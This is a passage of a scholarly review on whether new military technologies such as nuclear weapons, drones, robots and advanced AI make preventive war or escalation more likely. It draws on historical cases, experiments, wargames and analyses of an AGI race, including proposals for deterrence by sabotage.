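Close study of a few episodes avoids some of these problems. Talmadge's *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) examines three from the Cold War to assess whether new weapons make wars already under way escalate when they would otherwise have stayed limited.

Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. This definition comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Johnson (2021) builds on it in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*. Vertical escalation makes a war more violent, while horizontal escalation spreads it to new fronts. Either can be intentional or inadvertent. In Johnson's account, a government escalates intentionally when it knowingly crosses a line, perhaps to show resolve or to avoid defeat. It escalates inadvertently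 when it does something it considers harmless and the enemy sees a line crossed. (Accidents, such as the unauthorised use of a weapon, are a separate category.)

Talmadge expects technology to play different roles in deliberate and inadvertent escalation. Leaders who want to escalate may look for weapons that let them do it, in which case the political decision comes first. A weapon could contribute more to inadvertent escalation, particularly if it makes each side think it would gain by moving first.

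The three cases deal with new nuclear weapons, precision targeting, and attacks on command and control, the systems through which leaders direct their forces. The nuclear case is MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that relied on the threat of massive retaliation. Talmadge writes that the technologies and the threats "moved in opposite directions". According to a review of Talmadge's study in the online magazine South Asian Voices, the technology needed to carry out the threat was still rudimentary when NATO adopted the strategy. By the time the weapons had improved enough to make MC 48 feasible, at least in theory, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation.

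The NATO case is good evidence against the idea that better weapons automatically make governments more willing to escalate, but weaker evidence that technology didn't matter, because Soviet nuclear weapons were improving in the same years. NATO would therefore have suffered more in a nuclear war, and bargaining theorists would expect that to make a government cautious. NATO also never had to fight the war it was planning for, so the case concerns threats and plans, and nobody knows how its leaders would have behaved under attack.

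Precision targeting and attacks on command and control look more likely to cause inadvertent escalation. A state might bomb an enemy's radars and communications just to win a conventional battle. If the enemy also used them to control its nuclear forces, it could conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Yet Grauer reports that, across the three cases, Talmadge found that new capabilities rarely created incentives to escalate on their own. More often, they sped up pressures that already existed for political and military reasons. In later work, still in progress in 2023, Talmadge reached a similar preliminary finding about conflicts in which new weapons first appeared. Where a new technology did contribute to escalation, policymakers had usually intended it to.

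The 2019 study concludes that technology is "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". A weapon can fit this description and still raise the risk of escalation. Suppose leaders want to escalate in one war out of ten, but cannot do it without a particular weapon. Introducing that weapon raises the risk of escalation from zero to 10%, even though the weapon is never sufficient because escalation also depends on politics.

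Three cases are also very few. Even if new weapons were the main cause of escalation in half of all such episodes, three episodes picked at random would include no example one time in eight. Talmadge chose the cases deliberately, which is a sensible way to study how escalation works but cannot show how often technology causes it. The study does cast doubt on the claim that new weapons usually cause escalation by themselves.

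### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest historical parallels to a preventive war over a technology are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear sites and armed forces, and the United States joined with its own strikes, Operation Midnight Hammer. These attacks fit the logic of Fearon's model of preventive war.

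Governments have often let rivals' nuclear programmes go ahead. Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons without any rival bombing their facilities. American officials considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but decided against it both times. The prospect of a rival acquiring nuclear weapons is therefore not enough to bring about an attack. This is consistent with the model, in which a large shift in power leads to war only if the expected losses from fighting are small enough by comparison, but it is also consistent with hostility mattering more than the shift in power.

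Iran illustrates how hard these explanations are to separate. Its rivals had worried about its nuclear programme for more than twenty years before Israel attacked in June 2025, so the programme's existence cannot explain the timing, just as the weapons of 1914 cannot explain why war began that July. The programme had advanced, but an attack had also become easier because Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in 2024. The two countries had fired missiles at each other that year, and each had reasons for hostility besides the nuclear programme. A preventive motive probably mattered, but we can't tell from this case whether it would have led to war without the damaged defences and the earlier exchange of missiles.

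New technology can also make it easier to stop a rival from gaining power. The computer virus Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Trinkunas and Lin note that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in Midnight Hammer. Easier methods make an attack more tempting, but sabotage can also slow a rival's rise without open war, and in Fearon's model a slow rise is safer than a sudden one. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

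The record of attacks also leaves out programmes that states abandoned, or never started, because they expected a rival to bomb them. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, this should happen whenever a rival can see the work in time. A list of attacks will therefore include many cases in which the attacker was unsure what it would find, like the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but omit those in which the threat of attack deterred the state. Scholars who count only attacks will underestimate how much the fear of preventive attack affects which weapons states try to build.

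### Russian confidence before 2022

New weapons often do less than people expect. Sechser and colleagues give the example of poison gas, which was supposed to transform warfare but proved less practical than ordinary explosives and easier to counter. Firearms had little effect on military power until armies developed good tactics for using them. A government that goes to war because it trusts a new weapon therefore runs a considerable risk of disappointment.

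*False Sense of Supremacy* (2023) argues that emerging technologies made Russia overconfident before it invaded Ukraine, then largely failed to bring victories. In its account, the technologies raised the risk of escalation by changing what leaders thought an offensive would cost. This is close to the bargaining view, although the strict version of the theory would also require an explanation of why a rational government overestimated its own weapons.

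Trinkunas and Lin agree that the advanced ballistic missiles, hypersonic weapons and cyberweapons used in the war in Ukraine have not performed as prewar predictions suggested. It is harder to show that these weapons influenced Russia's decision to invade. Russian overconfidence is plausible, but how much the technology contributed to it is uncertain. Moscow may have expected a quick victory mainly because it thought Ukraine's government would collapse, and it might have invaded with older weapons too. The argument would be much stronger if historians found that Russian officials had said beforehand that the invasion depended on the new technology.

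Early in the war, President Putin placed Russia's nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime", and in the autumn of 2022 the Biden administration seriously worried that Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons in Ukraine. *False Sense of Supremacy* connects the risk of nuclear escalation to the earlier overconfidence. As the new weapons failed, Russia relied more on nuclear weapons and nuclear threats, and it may do so even more after the war if its conventional forces are weak.

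Trinkunas and Lin concluded in 2026 that new technologies had so far not contributed to nuclear escalation. Their disagreement with *False Sense of Supremacy* is partly about what counts as escalation. No one has used a nuclear weapon in the war, but if threats and alerts count, new weapons may have contributed indirectly by encouraging an invasion that went badly. *False Sense of Supremacy* warns against complacency because future crises may involve more actors and leave less time for decisions. Trinkunas and Lin say it is too early to tell, but suggest that new weapons may let states achieve a lot on the battlefield without using nuclear weapons.

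The threats did affect American policy. Janice Stein, cited by Trinkunas and Lin, found that Putin's manipulation of uncertainty led the Biden administration to signal more clearly what it would not give Ukraine. This is consistent with Fearon's result that costless messages change nothing, because an alert may slightly raise the chance of a mistake, and nuclear war is so destructive that even a small chance of it matters. If nuclear use would be 200 times as bad for Washington as withholding a certain missile from Ukraine, then a 0.5% chance that sending the missile would provoke nuclear use is reason enough to withhold it.

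As American restraint slowed supplies, Ukraine put more effort into its own cruise missiles and long-range drones. The war is therefore an example of nuclear deterrence pushing a state to develop new weapons, while most of this research is about the reverse effect.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several times since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The review in South Asian Voices applies Talmadge's argument to two of these conflicts. In 1999 Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil area of Kashmir. Its operational plan and its aim of making Kashmir an international issue were both older than the tests. The review concludes there is little evidence that nuclear weapons encouraged the operation.

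The age of Pakistan's plan for Kargil can also support the opposite conclusion. If Pakistan had the plan and the motive for years but acted only after the nuclear tests, its leaders may have thought that nuclear weapons would deter India from retaliating on a large scale. The timing doesn't prove this, but it makes Kargil weak evidence that technology doesn't matter.

The 2019 crisis supports Talmadge better. After an attack in Pulwama that India blamed on Pakistan, Indian aircraft bombed a target at Balakot, inside Pakistan. Prime Minister Modi later regretted that India did not yet have its new Rafale fighters for the air battle that followed. India was determined enough to attack without the Rafales, so they cannot have been necessary for the attack. The review nevertheless argues that technology may have more independent influence in South Asia than it had in the Cold War, because the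 two countries are neighbours, mistrust each other deeply and are unequal in strength. A modest improvement on one side can make the weaker side fear a first strike.

India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, this time with large numbers of drones. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India responded on 7 May by striking what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan. Over the next few days both sides sent drones across the border, and by 10 May they were firing missiles at each other's military bases. They agreed to a ceasefire that day.

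Lin-Greenberg (2019) notes in *Remote Controlled Restraint* that many scholars and policymakers share Gartzke's fear that remote weapons will lead states to use force more often. The fighting in May 2025 neither confirms nor refutes this. India retaliated because of the killings in April, and it had also retaliated after Pulwama, when drones were not an important part of the fighting. The order of events fits two possible effects of drones once the exchange began. They may have helped it continue by giving each government a low-risk way to answer the last attack, and they may have delayed something worse, if the alternative was to send pilots or fire missiles sooner.

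The contrast with the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan shows why it is hard to guess even whether drones make escalation more or less likely. Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft, captured the pilot and returned him two days later, which helped both governments to de-escalate. If the aircraft had been a drone, Pakistan would have had no pilot to return. But there would also have been no risk of a pilot dying, and a death would have made it much harder for India to de-escalate.

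## Experiments, surveys and wargames with people

Researchers can put many people through the same imaginary crisis and change one detail, such as whether a lost aircraft had a pilot. If they assign people to the two versions at random, any difference in behaviour comes from that detail or from chance. They can't do this with a real crisis, such as the one between India and Pakistan in 2019, when Pakistan captured the pilot of an aircraft and nobody can know what would have happened if it had been a drone. Experiments are especially useful for separating private information from shifting power, because governments in every real crisis have had secrets and historians can't observe the same crisis without them.

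### Promises that a computer enforces

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) turned Fearon's two main explanations for war into a game in which pairs of players act as national leaders and divide a prize of ten points, worth 50 cents each. A war costs each player two points. At first the two countries, A and B, are equally strong, and a war would give each of them five points before costs. Later A becomes stronger, and a war would give it seven points and B three, again before costs. In the first stage, A makes a demand, which B can accept or answer with war. If B accepts, A confirms its demand in the second stage, and B can again accept or fight.

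In one version the computer holds A to its first demand, and in the other A can change it. If A can change its demand, it should ask for nine points in the second stage, because by then B could expect only one point from a war. B can get three points by fighting at once, so it should attack no matter what A demands in the first stage. If the computer holds A to a demand of seven, B gets three points in peace and has no reason to fight.

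Quek also varied whether the players knew each other's cost of war or only that it lay between zero and four points.

Quek found that conflict rose sharply when A could break its promise. The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* reports a similar effect when B could attack without waiting to hear A's demand. Keeping the costs secret made no significant difference.

The experiment is good evidence that unenforceable promises cause fighting, but poor evidence that secrecy doesn't. When A can break its promise, the theory predicts war whether or not costs are secret, so secrecy should make no difference. Secrecy could have mattered when the computer enforced the promise, but the numbers used in the game made that unlikely. An A that considered every cost from zero to four equally likely would do best by demanding six or seven points. Every player actually had a cost of two, and a B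 with that cost does at least as well by accepting a demand for seven as by fighting. Careful players would therefore have kept the peace without knowing each other's costs. The game also hid only costs, not strength, and Fey and Ramsay consider uncertainty about strength more dangerous.

### Japan's deadline in 1941

Quek then looked for the same reasoning in a real decision, Japan's choice to attack the United States. Japan's leaders left unusually full notes of the conferences where ministers and military chiefs debated war. Quek used only these notes, from July to December 1941, because it is easy to pick out convenient quotations from leaders' private remarks.

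At the main conference in July, Japan's leaders accepted that their plans in Asia might bring war with Britain and the United States, but they heard no specific plan to attack the Americans. An American oil embargo began on 1 August. At a meeting in September, the first three speakers all argued that Japan's position would worsen with time. The head of the planning board warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July. Briefing papers for the meeting predicted that if Japan gave way for the sake of a temporary peace, a stronger United States was "sure to demand more and more concessions on our part". The position they described is very close to that of the declining state in Fearon's model.

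The September conference agreed to complete preparations for war by late October, and a November conference set early December as the deadline for war. The foreign minister, Togo, told the November meeting that the schedule left hardly any time for diplomacy. Quek highlights this because the formal model leaves out how a declining state's own deadline makes a negotiated settlement harder to reach.

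The change between July and September is hard to explain if the argument about decline was only a pretext, because leaders could have used a pretext earlier. However, the embargo both weakened Japan month by month and gave it a new reason to seize other countries' oil. The navy's chief of staff wanted a quick attack partly to capture sources of raw materials. The records therefore show that Japan's leaders reasoned in line with the theory, but not that decline alone would have led them to war. Quek also chose the case because it had a sharp shift in power, so we can't use it to estimate how often such shifts lead to war. And because the shift came from a trade measure, the case tests the commitment problem but not the effects of technology.

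### Preventive war among students in Nanjing

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, University of Nottingham, 2022) reports a larger set of experiments with 470 students in Nanjing, China. In each of two stages, a rising player offers a declining player a share of ten tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each player five tokens, and the winner takes all twenty. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30% chance in the second.

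Fighting immediately is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can hand over all ten tokens in the first stage but has no reason to give anything in the second, so peace is worth at most ten tokens and the declining player should attack. This is a two-stage version of the condition for preventive war in Fearon's model. If the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage is 70%, attacking is worth only nine tokens, and a large enough first offer should prevent an attack.

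Abbink and colleagues compared this basic game with six variations.

| Version of the game | Prediction | Games with an attack in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift in power | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding promise about the second stage | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of typed conversation beforehand | War | 28.9% |
| Same opponent for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
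| Fighting costs nine tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs one token | War | 71.8% |

A smaller shift and a binding promise both reduced attacks, but by far less than the theory predicts. It predicts that every declining player would attack in the basic game and that none would in either of those two versions. Binding promises reduced attacks less than predicted partly because rising players often offered too little. When they bound themselves to give at least 11 tokens, the declining player attacked 31.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% when they offered less. Rising players gained nothing on average from being able to bind themselves. They fought less often, but they sometimes gave away more than they needed to, and the declining players got the benefit.

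The most surprising result is that two minutes of conversation cut attacks by almost half, because in Fearon's theory free, nonbinding talk shouldn't prevent a war. The students often agreed to split everything equally, with the declining player getting either ten tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or five in each. The second arrangement requires trust, because the rising player could keep the last ten tokens. Declining players rejected a first offer of five tokens 66.1% of the time in the basic game, but only 31.2% of the time after a conversation.

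Merely announcing a plan for the second stage had no effect, so the conversations seem to have worked by helping players agree on what was fair. Students who are strangers with no quarrel can probably reach such agreement more easily than governments that have fought before.

The cost of fighting made the largest difference. With the same shift in power, players attacked in 26.8% of games when the cost was high and 71.8% when it was low. Together with the models of preventive war, these results suggest that a technology that lowers the cost of war is most dangerous when the balance of power is already shifting for another reason.

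In the main games, students earned about 64 yuan, or $10, for an hour. Quek argues that low stakes are not a serious flaw in such experiments, because the models depend on the relative sizes of the payoffs. Quek adds that people with lives at risk might trust each other even less, in which case the experiments would understate the danger. They could also overstate it, because leaders who may lose a city if they attack might wait longer for a deal than students who risk a few yuan.

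A more basic problem for studying technology is that the experimenters tell players exactly how and when strength will change, while real governments argue about whether a new weapon will change the balance of power at all. These games show how people behave when they are sure a shift is coming, but not whether any particular weapon would make a government sure of it.

### Sending a drone

Research on drones comes closer to real technology and, in part, to the people who would use it. Lin-Greenberg has studied whether drones make people more willing to start an operation and how people react to losing a drone.

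For the first half, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 78 officers at American military colleges in 2018. They read about a hostile state that had started to develop chemical weapons, then decided whether to recommend a raid on the plant. For one group, the raid would use special operations troops, for another crewed bombers, and for the third drones. All three groups read that the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the force and that success was moderately likely. Only 8% recommended the raid with troops and 31% with bombers, but 63% recommended it with drones. The groups had about 26 officers each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

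The officers' behavior was therefore consistent with Gartzke's prediction about conflict in which a side expects few losses. A third of those in the drone group explained their answer by the low risk to American forces. Others still refused, often because they doubted that the raid would work or feared that a failed raid would provoke the chemical attack it was meant to prevent.

The American public was less consistent. When 303 adults read the same story, between 52% and 61% wanted to launch the raid, with no significant difference between the three kinds of force. Lin-Greenberg then asked another 1,609 people how much they approved of such a raid, and varied its chance of success. This time drones raised approval. When success was likely, 77% approved of a raid with drones, 61% with crewed aircraft and 53% with ground troops. When success was unlikely, the figures were 40%, 20% and 16%.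 The chance of success mattered more to the public than the risk to American lives, since more people approved of sending troops on a raid that would probably work than of sending drones on one that would probably fail.

Lin-Greenberg also used a wargame, an exercise in which players act out a conflict under set rules. Seven teams of people with national security experience had to photograph a suspected terrorist training camp just across a tense border. Six sent an unarmed drone alone, and the seventh sent a drone with a crewed aircraft. Several players worried that an enemy could show captured airmen on television. Four of the seven teams thought the enemy would be more willing to shoot down a drone. Every team had to send an aircraft, so the exercise could show which type they preferred but not whether drones led them to fly more missions.

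### Losing a drone

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) examined how people respond after an enemy shoots down an aircraft. Seven teams, made up of 28 people with military experience, had half an hour to plan the American response. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three were told that it was a crewed aircraft, lost with all four people on board.

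None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and displays of force. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever kind of aircraft they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew would be 1 in 35.

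The discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia the bill. Players who had lost a crew spoke of obligation, and an army colonel said "the gloves are off". But most of the debate in both groups was practical. Three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would make the United States look irresolute or invite another attack. They wanted to deter Katunia but thought a strike was too likely to start a war.

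The wargame can't separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of losing four lives. A survey of 158 American officers did so by also including versions in which the pilot was captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

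Real incidents provide some support for the wargame's result. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if anyone had been on board. The Russian comparison is less controlled than the wargame, because the jet was the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months, and a government may react more strongly to a repeated attack.

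Wargame players know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than they would be in a crisis. The players in this game were Americans with military backgrounds, but civilian leaders would make the final decision and might care more about public opinion. The players responded to a script rather than an opposing team, so Katunia could not hit back. The exercise therefore measured only the first act of retaliation, and we don't know whether war or a settlement would have followed.

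### Whether cheaper force brings war

Lin-Greenberg's two sets of results show that drones make officers readier to use force, but that the loss of a drone provokes a smaller response. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. In a passage in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that states gain ways to hurt each other that are less severe than those they had before.

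This is a good objection to the simple claim that cheaper force leads to war, but it doesn't show that drones make war less likely overall. The officers in the survey were about twice as willing to launch a raid with drones as with bombers. Suppose drones therefore double the number of missions, and an enemy shoots down twice as large a share of them because it expects a mild response. There would then be four times as many shootdowns, and the total danger would fall only if each was less than a quarter as likely as the shootdown of a bomber to lead to a wider conflict. The wargame suggests a difference that large, but it had only seven teams, so the estimate is very rough. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that leaders may be quicker to shoot down drones, and reports another wargame in which they were.

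A drone's effect also depends on what the government would have done without it. If the government would have sent a crewed aircraft, using a drone removes the risk of dead or captured airmen. If it would have sent nothing, the drone adds a confrontation, and even a small chance of escalation makes matters worse. The wargames mostly concern the first case, while Gartzke worries about the second.

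Crewed aircraft are also not the only alternative to drones, as the American cyberattack on Iran shows. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, criticises studies that compare a single new technology with "traditional" forces, because states can choose among many means of using force. The drone experiments have this limitation too.

In the wargames, the players' willingness to fight changed with what they had just lost. The basic bargaining model leaves this out because it treats the losses both sides expect from war as fixed. The wargames also suggest that a technology can affect the chance of war by changing how the first clash feels to the side that loses it, even if the military balance stays the same.

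### Robots and a confrontation over a third country

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in August 2023, moves from drones to autonomous weapons. It combines a survey of Russian opinion with a formal model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, military robots could make war more likely by improving a state's chance of winning, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits of war. The dissertation treats each effect as uncertain, but each would give rivals of the United States a slightly stronger reason to use force against the third country.

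As with any gain in strength, the first effect is dangerous only if something stops the third country or its protector from conceding, such as doubt about how well the robots work or fear that one concession will lead to more. The second effect fits the Nanjing results, in which lower costs of fighting led to many more attacks. The third effect resembles Powell's point that a ruling faction may gain from a war that harms the country.

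RAND advises the United States to use technology to improve its chance of winning and lower the cost of mobilisation, with less emphasis on lowering the cost of fighting. Cheaper mobilisation is meant to make an American promise to defend the third country more believable. As with the cheap threats that Gartzke and Zegart disagree about, this works only if rivals care more about whether American forces will arrive than about how much loss Washington would accept once they had arrived.

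The Russian survey found that robots had no significant effect on public support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the greatest potential to change people's minds. The finding on robots counts somewhat against the fear that they would remove a domestic restraint on war, at least in Russia, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect. In Lin-Greenberg's American surveys, the choice between drones and troops made no significant difference in a sample of 303 people but a clear difference in a sample of 1,609, although the second survey also asked a different question. Russian leaders may not need much public support to start a war. Robots could still affect their decision by changing the expected cost of fighting or the chance of winning, which a survey of the public can't measure.

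## Analyses of advanced AI, shifting power and preventive attack

Preventive war would be most tempting if a technology could give one state lasting power over all the others. Some analysts expect this of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, or of superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of them. The United States and China are the leading competitors to build such systems. In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks if its rival's strength will soon jump by enough relative to the costs of war, and AGI or superintelligence could shift nearly all power to the rival.

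Almost everything analysts have written about advanced AI and preventive attack is deduction. They can observe how AI companies compete and how governments reacted to earlier weapons, but no race to AGI has finished, so nobody knows how a government would behave if it thought a rival was about to win one.

### A promise that the winner could break

Suppose the United States expects to build superintelligence next year and promises never to use it against China. Even if Chinese leaders think the promise is sincere, they can't be sure a later president would keep it. States keep agreements partly because they will need trade and allies in future. A state would need these much less if it had a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to get one's way in every area of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. China might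 therefore prefer to act while it can still stop the American project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that China would have a reason to act even if it trusted American intentions, because the United States might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. This second fear is not a commitment problem in Fearon's sense, and a promise of restraint would not relieve it. But such an accident would also harm the United States, so the rivals share an interest in preventing it, though they have no such shared interest when the question is which of them will dominate the other.

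Speed makes the first fear worse, because a sudden gain in strength is more dangerous than a gradual one. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a company that builds an AI as good as the best human researchers, runs it at 100 times human pace and makes 10,000 copies. Even if this made AI research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. The size of this speedup is a further assumption, and so is the idea that military power would rise as quickly as the AI improved.

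Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. His example shows that the case for preventive attack can persuade thoughtful people. But the United States did not follow his advice, and governments have more often tolerated a rival's nuclear programme than bombed it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same reasoning to argue against a race to build superintelligence. An American government might want to race because it believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if both beliefs are true, China must see an American lead as a threat to its survival, so racing makes a great-power war more likely. They argue that a race would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy.

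Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, both racing is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 4, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better to race whatever the other did. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence will value racing alone less, so it is more likely to see a trust dilemma. One that is confident of keeping control may see a prisoner's dilemma, in which case trusting the other state to hold back would not be enough reason to do the same.

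*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. Models like these can show which beliefs would lead to a race or a war. But the modeller chooses the payoffs, so the models are not evidence of what either government believes.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any project aimed at dominance, so no state would attempt one.

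Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe measures. Spies first find out what a project is doing. Hackers or insiders then quietly spoil its training or make its chips fail more often. If that isn't enough, a state can openly use cyberattacks against power plants and cooling systems, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think defence is impractical, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

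The proposal resembles one case in Debs and Monteiro's theory, where a state has no reason to start a weapons programme if its rival can see the work and stop it in time. Mazarr doubts that AI fits this case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

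The objection about targets is strong against bombing but weaker against hacking, which Hendrycks and colleagues mainly rely on. Hacking, however, may not achieve enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it implausible that deterrence would stop AI progress permanently, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a while. If those projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. MAIM's threats therefore seem most credible at the bottom of the escalation ladder, where they would have the least effect.

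Covert sabotage has a second problem. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of AI training are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so saboteurs would have good cover. But a government that can't distinguish sabotage from an ordinary failure may not realise that anyone is trying to deter it. It may also blame a rival for a software bug and retaliate.

Lowering the cost of attack can also lead to many mistakes. In the earlier example of secret arming, it increased the share of attacks that hit states with no programme. If AI sabotage follows the same pattern, most of it could hit data centres that run ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and want states to agree on ways to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. They also want each side to know in advance which measures the other would take, and to build large data centres far from cities.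 They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope states will use the time to agree on inspections.

### What would make an attack worthwhile

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, presents a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI."

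A simple version of the bargaining model shows why beliefs matter so much and what else does. Let L be what a state would lose if its rival won the race, q the chance it gives to that loss, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and c the expected cost of attacking. The state gains by attacking if

q × s × L > c.

Suppose L is 1, q is 0.3 and s is 0.5, so an attack is worth 0.15. Missile strikes that might start a war, with an expected cost of 0.3, are not worthwhile. If the government becomes convinced that its rival will win, and q rises to 0.7, an attack is worth 0.35 and the strikes become worthwhile, although only the government's opinion has changed. Covert sabotage that works only 10% of the time is worth 0.03 even when q is 0.3, so it is worthwhile if it costs 0.02. On these numbers, sabotage would be common long before war was likely.

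The size of L depends on how much power AGI would bring and how long a lead would last. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would blunt even a large advantage. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and think that even a leading state would be unsure how far ahead it was. A state that expects to catch up within months has little reason to risk a war. A slower shift in power also makes war less attractive, because it leaves time to respond in other ways.

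The chance of success, s, may be lower for AI than it was for nuclear programmes. An attacker can destroy a data centre, but the engineers would still know how to train the model, and copies of it might exist elsewhere. Most attacks would therefore only delay the rival's programme. The delay is very valuable if the attacker can use it to catch up, but has little value otherwise.

Outsiders can partly observe what Chinese leaders believe about AGI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that more influential figures in China than in America seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism should make a preventive attack less likely for now. But if the sceptics are wrong and realise it late, q could rise suddenly, at a point when quiet sabotage would no longer be enough.

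In a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette, the political scientist Karl Mueller and two RAND colleagues considered six ways that AI could lead to a major war and concluded that it probably won't. Patell and Guest place this group at the low end of expert opinion about preventive conflict, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

Mueller explains some of the reasons for doubt in his own essay in the 2025 collection. For AI to cause a war, it would have to give leaders a new motive, such as insecurity or a belief that they were invincible, and deterrence would then have to fail. Leaders often have motives for war, but wars between states are rare, particularly over the past 80 years. The harm that a war between great powers would do is obvious, and leaders seldom knowingly take large risks. China might also prefer to let American companies do the expensive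 pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use, in which case an attack would destroy something it wanted.

The observed rarity of war is good evidence against treating a preventive war over AI as the default. It is weaker evidence about a government that expects to lose its independence if it waits, because few governments in those 80 years have faced such a choice with a nuclear-armed rival. Mueller allows for this when he says deterrence should work as well as before unless leaders believe AI has made the world much more dangerous.

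If beliefs are this important, public discussion of AGI could raise the risk of war. Import AI describes a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They can either tell governments how powerful AI may become or keep quiet and hope for the best. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential, but doubts that the American government could control the message, because companies exaggerate to attract investors. Silence would work only as long as foreign governments could not reach the same conclusion themselves.

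### Whether a long wait or a fast race is more dangerous

The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries more about private information than about broken promises. In the 2025 collection, Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Governments then tend to assume the worst. Kreps compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. A faster race in which each side could see the other's progress might therefore be safer than a slow, secretive one.

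Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions. If rivals used similar tools, they might at least agree on the likely consequences.

Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, in effect replies that speed is itself the danger, though the two essays appeared together and neither answers the other directly. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task that people now do on them, better and more cheaply. Nuclear rivals had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up hotlines, but in AI the competitive position can change within weeks. A government might therefore think it has very little time to stop a rival, and strike on incomplete information. Brundage calls this a preemptive war, but in bargaining theory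 it is a preventive war. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and escalate before people can intervene.

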